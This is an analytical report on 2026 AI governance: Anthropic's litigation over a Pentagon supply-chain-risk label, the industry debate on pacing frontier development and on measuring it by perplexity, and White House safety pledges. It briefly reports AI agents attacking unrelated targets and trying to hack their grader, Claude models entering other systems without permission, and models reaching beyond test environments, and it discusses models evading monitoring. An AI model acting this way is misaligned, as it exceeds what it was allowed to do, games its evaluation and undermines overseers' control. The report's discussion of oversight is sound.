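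Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google supported the company, though their employers had not. They filed a brief in a personal capacity on 13 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people working on AI warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. Technology trade groups, retired officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs. AFPI says it filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

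### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions under one law. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The two final rulings also conflict in several ways.

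| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | A 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Main reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
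| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Lawful, or harmless |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different definitions explain much of the conflict. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic had shown that it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use the old versions forever. The majority held that, under the 2018 act, the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny).

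The courts also disagreed about the effect of publicity. Lin found that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for arguing in public. She pointed to Michael's memorandum, in which he complained that Anthropic was "leveraging DOW's ongoing good faith negotiations for Anthropic's own public relations". The same restrictions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly.

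The appeals court accepted the government's explanation. But in the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the speech the court discussed was Anthropic's support for regulating AI, which the company had expressed for years without penalty. Lin was concerned with Anthropic's decision to take this dispute to the press. Michael's own words better support her finding, though the refusal and the publicity came so close together that nobody can be sure what would have happened if Anthropic had refused silently.

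On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling stops the department from enforcing Hegseth's wider boycott, and stops most of the other agencies she considered from carrying out Trump's order.

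### Did the public positions prevent a deal?

If audience costs explain the failure, the two sides' public vows should have ruled out terms that both would have accepted in private. Hegseth wrote that the department's position "has never wavered and will never waver", and Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

The two sides had disagreed before the vows, though. In private, Amodei had defended the same two restrictions from the start, and Michael had rejected them. They also kept bargaining after the vows. The department offered to drop its loophole phrases the morning after Amodei's public refusal. Five days after Hegseth had called his decision final, Michael thought a deal was very close. People at Anthropic or advising Amodei told Axios that they had been "within inches" of one.

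OpenAI's contract is better evidence that a deal was possible, at least on surveillance. The department got the phrase it had publicly insisted on, and OpenAI got a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. Anthropic's talks had reportedly failed over roughly the same subject three days earlier. In the testing example near the start, each vow was about a number of days, so any retreat was obvious. A vow about a phrase like "all lawful uses" is easier to keep, because the parties can add conditions that change what the phrase allows.

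A compromise on autonomous weapons is harder to identify. OpenAI's text follows the department's policy on when a human must stay in control, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that did not depend on that policy. Michael's email suggests he believed he had found acceptable wording, but he may not have been able to get the department to agree to it. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios in late March that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted "any lawful use".

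Audience costs explain the period after 4 March better. By then, signing a contract would have meant Hegseth buying from a company he had officially called a security risk, and Amodei's leaked insults made a settlement even more embarrassing. But personal dislike would have had much the same effect, and almost everyone else involved told Axios that the talks would have succeeded without those two men. Lin thought the record was consistent with a plan to punish Anthropic publicly and then settle quietly, and by April other parts of the government were discussing Anthropic's newest model with the company.

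The dispute strengthened the norm against mass surveillance of Americans but weakened the norm that a supplier may restrict lawful military use. The department never defended mass surveillance of Americans, and the argument over what counts as surveillance produced a clearer published ban in OpenAI's contract. But the department rejected the idea that suppliers may restrict lawful military use, and it imposed a heavy penalty for doing so. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, described the choice facing whichever company replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

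## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI development

In late summer 2026, while still fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic was talking privately with OpenAI and Google about AI safety. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for pacing, which means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The leaders of three rival companies endorsed the idea the same day. Other executives attacked it, and by December its supporters disagreed about what to measure and when to slow down.

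### The private talks

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in mid-September that the three companies had discussed setting up such a body before Amodei spoke out. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed at a Washington briefing that OpenAI had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Outsiders therefore learned that the talks existed and roughly what their subject was, but not what each company had offered or refused.

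The AI companies were recommending cooperation in public without mentioning that it had started. Competition law may explain some of that reticence. Earlier in the year, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms pay for their own supervision. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that Hassabis expected the AI industry to fund the new body too, because testing would need expensive experts and computing power. Elon Musk had suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two. A few days before Amodei's essay, Lehane had written that OpenAI would cooperate with other frontier developers with or without government support.

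### 12 September

Amodei's essay followed a run of alarming news. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of that risk above 10% within ten years. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI.

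Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reconstructs the day itself, a Saturday.

| Time (Eastern) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a 3,800-word essay calling for pacing |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | Quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" |
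| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |
| Late evening | David Sacks, former Trump official | Dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government |

Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. But he didn't specify what Amodei was right about, or what SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, would do differently. Altman was more specific in an interview released that day, saying OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He also called Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company a "great idea" that OpenAI would copy, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

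Three of the four companies had been discussing safety privately for weeks, which makes the speed of these endorsements less surprising but doesn't show that anyone planned the day's events. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that the industry may have had no other way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Executives could have written those posts out of fear of AI or fear of Congress.

### Amodei's three steps

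In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he says had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his own judgement, and the attack on Hugging Face caused too little damage to confirm it.

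He says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Current models show these problems, and he thinks even a year or two of additional study could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that society needs time for "the necessary public deliberations".

Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step comes first because the others depend on it. If a developer promises to hold back a model for two months, outsiders cannot see whether its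 researchers are already using it, but an embedded evaluator could. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei argues that they can slow down by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese developers will overtake them.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. ABC News describes possible agreements of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei likens the last to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

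### Who objected, and to what

Amodei proposed that developers should slow down when safety work falls behind, and that they should do so together, under common rules. Critics who reject either part of this norm dispute its validity, while those who accept both parts but argue about who decides, or how, dispute its application.

| Critic | Main objection | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Fears of AI ending humanity are "a hoax" | Validity |
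| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough, so no new laws are needed | Validity of common rules |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should ensure its own safety | Validity of common rules |
| David Sacks | Slowing lets China catch up, and the companies may not mean it | Validity and sincerity |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | A handful of companies must not control the process | Application |
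| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | The largest developers would write rules for their rivals | Mostly application |
| Dave Karpf, political communication scholar | The industry cannot police itself | Application |

Zuckerberg did not deny that a developer might need to slow down. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive "to move at the pace required to train its models safely", partly because it could face "significant liability" for harm. This argument is reasonable for accidents that hurt customers, but weaker for the danger Amodei described, because a developer that slows down alone can lose business long before a careless rival does enough damage to be worth suing. Liability also does little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

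Huang may be right that innovation and safety are compatible, but that doesn't show that competition will produce both. He also sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost him money. Amodei's interests deserve the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

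Nadella's objection damaged the norm least. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but wanted universities, other countries and the rest of the industry to have a say. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely but criticized Anthropic for treating Claude like a person, which he thinks makes the risks worse.

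Sacks spent much of the day promoting the argument about China. Then he wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season trick. This test of sincerity is only partly fair, because a company can sincerely want a limit on all developers and still refuse to slow down while its competitors continue. But Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to admit evaluators or accept a small delay, and refusing those steps would have justified Sacks's suspicion.

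Smaller competitors also made the charge of regulatory capture. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Gomez calling the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". Hassabis's plan gives the charge some support, since a standards body that depends on the largest developers for money and expertise might hesitate to offend them. The proposed laws support it less. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs, would require independent audits of only the top developers, so their smaller rivals would not bear that cost. In November, Amodei argued that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that new rules should not weaken companies' liability for harm, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a single weak national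 law and protection from lawsuits.

The most practical objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is that AI evaluators are unlike bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, cannot impose penalties. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, but until a law exists, a developer can ignore what the evaluators find.

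### The lawsuits

US law generally lets a developer slow down on its own but not agree with rivals to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. Yildirim reports that some legal experts think a coordinated pause in AI could violate the Act. A public-spirited motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

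Private talks are risky because plaintiffs, who rarely find a signed agreement, usually ask a court to infer one from similar behaviour and other evidence, such as earlier meetings. Saying everything in public doesn't remove the risk, since executives can use public remarks to signal to each other. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a conference call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. In the case of AI, several weeks of private talks followed by four similar statements in nine hours would interest a plaintiff's lawyer, although saying that everyone ought to slow down is different from agreeing to do it.

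A lawsuit followed almost immediately. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. On this theory, subscribers pay the same monthly fee for a worse model than competition would have produced. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and probably also that it slowed development, which Sacks had doubted it would do.

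The companies disagreed about how much legal protection they needed. Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, for instance through waivers. Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver, and cited airlines, which already share safety information. The two may have had different activities in mind. Companies can share a warning about an escaped model without limiting what any of them sells, whereas a shared limit on the pace of development restricts output by design.

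A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt some sharing of information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control, and Chinese attempts to steal data. According to Claims Journal, the exemption wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down AI development. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of even the general idea of an exemption, because the companies requesting it were also asking for regulations that could keep out new competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), two critics of the industry call the request "a ruse".

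On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a second suit, from the opposite side of the dispute. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and cited the executives' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in a separate article that month. Executives' public warnings can therefore be used against their companies whether the companies slow down together or continue development. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the executives to say less. If they did, the public would lose some of its best information about what the developers believe.

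### What a speed limit should measure

On 22 November OpenAI published data that companies usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of progress based on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He acknowledged that the data gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

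A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Averaging the loss over a test text gives the log-perplexity, and raising e to that average gives the perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

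Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his solution in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*: developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first one until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

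The recent figures give developers little time to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's results and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the earlier rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains the change.

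Comparing two companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. A limit at 0.70 would stop only the second company, although neither model is better. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also need to test their models on the same text and make sure that none of the models had trained on it.

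Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution", but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the objections and includes his examples.

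The loss measure does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 yet scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also easily evade the limit by changing their training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

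Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve as much attention as performance. These measures are closer to the danger but easier to dispute. Two laboratories can check a loss figure by running the same calculation, whereas the result of an evasion test depends on how hard the testers try and whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

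Each company also had a commercial interest in its answer. A simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. It would also not restrict reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz observes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. Kaplan's examples are still valid, because he took them from OpenAI's models and o3 was plainly stronger than GPT-4.5.

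The two scientists also described the proposal differently. Pachocki wrote that developers should "jointly" establish norms and wanted an industry standard. In Kaplan's summary, labs could "individually" use the measure and each adopt the limits. Kaplan gave no legal reason for choosing "individually", but it is the safer word under competition law.

### When to slow, and who goes first

Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The government could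 also block a dangerous model, under a defined procedure meant to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short of what is needed. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, as a signal to China, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. They therefore disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and measuring capabilities better won't resolve that disagreement.

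They also disagree about what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei favours holding back models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety catches up. A popular version of this idea would require a company to present a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape control, and to stop if the case does not convince outside auditors. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares this to braking only at the edge of a cliff, with brakes that may work less well than the driver expected. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a very capable model, so commercial pressure could lead auditors to approve weak ones.

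Lifland and Westover prefer to cap the computing power that companies use to improve AI. A cap can start before anyone proves that a particular model is dangerous. It is hard to decide which work should count toward the cap, since a safety experiment can also make a model more useful. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little, because companies will relabel their work to escape the cap (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). That is sensible if the aim is to slow progress, but it would also slow some of the safety research that the extra time is for.

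Another argument was about whether one company should stop before the others. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but had criticised campaigners who concentrate on "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. On 3 November, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research and defines the pause to suit its own teams. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and starts training again if no other company follows.

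Irving also denies that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep such a promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals were doing or would do, and companies seldom act on evidence like that. If four developers each promise to slow down once the other three have, all four can keep their promises without ever slowing down. A developer that stops first gives the others something definite to respond to, and it can limit its losses by resuming.

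Those losses could still be serious at the current rate of progress, and a failed pause might discourage anyone from trying again. Irving's plan is also legally awkward. A developer that stops alone has made no agreement, but if it announces that it will resume unless its rivals join in, it is openly asking them to restrict output. Lawyers would probably advise it to announce the pause without the condition, which would remove much of the pressure on the other companies.

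### What the companies did

The clearest change in conduct is the use of embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. The White House accord of 29 September had already encouraged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's matching promise probably resulted from the public exchange, since Altman made it in direct response to the essay.

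The companies also published more about themselves. In the same September document, Anthropic gave figures for how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. When OpenAI released its loss data in November, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow. Kaplan did so twelve days after OpenAI's release, writing that he was "responding in kind". This exchange is the best argument for publicity in the whole episode, because if the companies had shared the same figures privately, they would have taken a greater legal risk and the public would have learned nothing.

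They changed their actual speed much less. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that a 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation by about two months. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a delay can postpone AI progress by much less than its own length.

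OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 was potentially expensive, and Karpf criticised Amodei for not delaying Anthropic's own sale. But a company can postpone a share sale without slowing its model training.

Common limits had been proposed but not adopted. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ideas for pacing that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating what a limit should measure. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed only a general direction, so neither can easily break his word. Anthropic could break its 14-day rule, but for now only its own staff and evaluators would be able to notice.

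## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing, six companies signed a page of safety promises at the White House. Seven companies had made similar promises there in July 2023, under President Joe Biden. Both times, officials and executives settled the wording in private and then published it. No contract or statute backed either set of promises, so the pressure to keep them depended largely on what outsiders could check.

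### The eight commitments of 2023

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. All sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which filled three pages, and intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

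Little is publicly known about how the commitments were drafted. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of AI. The White House published no drafts and did not ask for public comment, so outsiders can't tell who proposed which clause.

In the July 2023 version, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, so they did not affect anything the companies were already selling. Some of the promises also described existing practice. OpenAI, for example, had asked outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it.

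In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Without that change, a smaller developer such as Cohere could have signed and had very few obligations until it built a model more powerful than GPT-4.

### Scoring the companies

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first thorough check of the pledges. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the phrase required. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

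Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. The seventh commitment, for instance, includes "protecting children" without specifying how.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, with outside help | 3 | 35% |
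| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on major problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

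OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The companies averaged 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. One would expect a better fit if the first group had helped to write them.

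Companies were most willing to publish information that helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let government testers examine their models directly. None of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

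The percentages look more exact than they are. A company that makes no audio or images automatically earned all four points for labelling them. If such a company had 11 out of 30 points, it would score 37%, but without those four points it would have 7 out of 26, or 27%. Wang and colleagues also give two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they count as meeting none of the three requirements in one place and all three in the other.

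A more important limit is that the researchers counted a company's silence as failure. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights from theft. The low score on security therefore doesn't show that the companies were careless. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers also couldn't tell what the companies would have done without signing the commitments.

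The study is therefore a better measure of how much outsiders could see than of how well the companies behaved. *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine found the most progress on testing and labelling, and less on information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their own results.

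The researchers recommended that future pledges define what counts as success, suit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify the results. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its commitments, though the researchers did not treat the page as proof that it had met them.

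### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the 2023 White House pledges. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

Each company promised to decide which risks from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. It also promised to publish its plan before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Because the companies set their own limits, a company could easily keep the first promise by setting lax ones. The publication deadline was easier for outsiders to check than any of the 2023 commitments, and several companies missed it.

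### The talks of summer 2026

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the companies' 2023 promises alone. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, with no government power to approve or block a release. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed a much longer review.

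The public learned of the next round of talks at the start of July, when the *Financial Times* reported that the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models and that an announcement could come within a week. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad. Outsiders thus knew what the talks were about, but not what any company had offered.

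The announcement took longer than a week. According to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the White House met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August to review a finished framework. Companies could submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release. The framework also had a classified threshold, apparently for deciding which models it covered. If so, even outsiders who read the whole text could not tell whether a company that skipped the tests had broken its promise.

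### The accord of 29 September

By September the companies had stronger reasons to make commitments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The debate over slowing AI development was also at its most intense.

The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The name came from Trump, who ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). He published the accord on his social media site, with one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes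 the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
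3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. The text says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

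| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven companies | Six companies |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to test new models | An independent auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Role of the board | None | A committee oversees the controls and audits |
| Public reports | Required for important new models | Not required |
| Deadlines | None | None at first, five added in December |
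| Penalty | None | None |

The accord provides for closer scrutiny inside the company than the 2023 commitments did, but less disclosure outside it. An auditor who examines training controls could find problems that tests on a finished model would miss, but under the accord the findings go to the board. Researchers trying to repeat the 2025 scoring would have even less information to work with.

Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026. The list of signatures doesn't show whether they refused or were not asked. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had welcomed deliberate pacing earlier that month, so the company's absence is weak evidence that it opposed safety controls. Meta signed the 2026 accord, although it had refused to sign the European code a year earlier.

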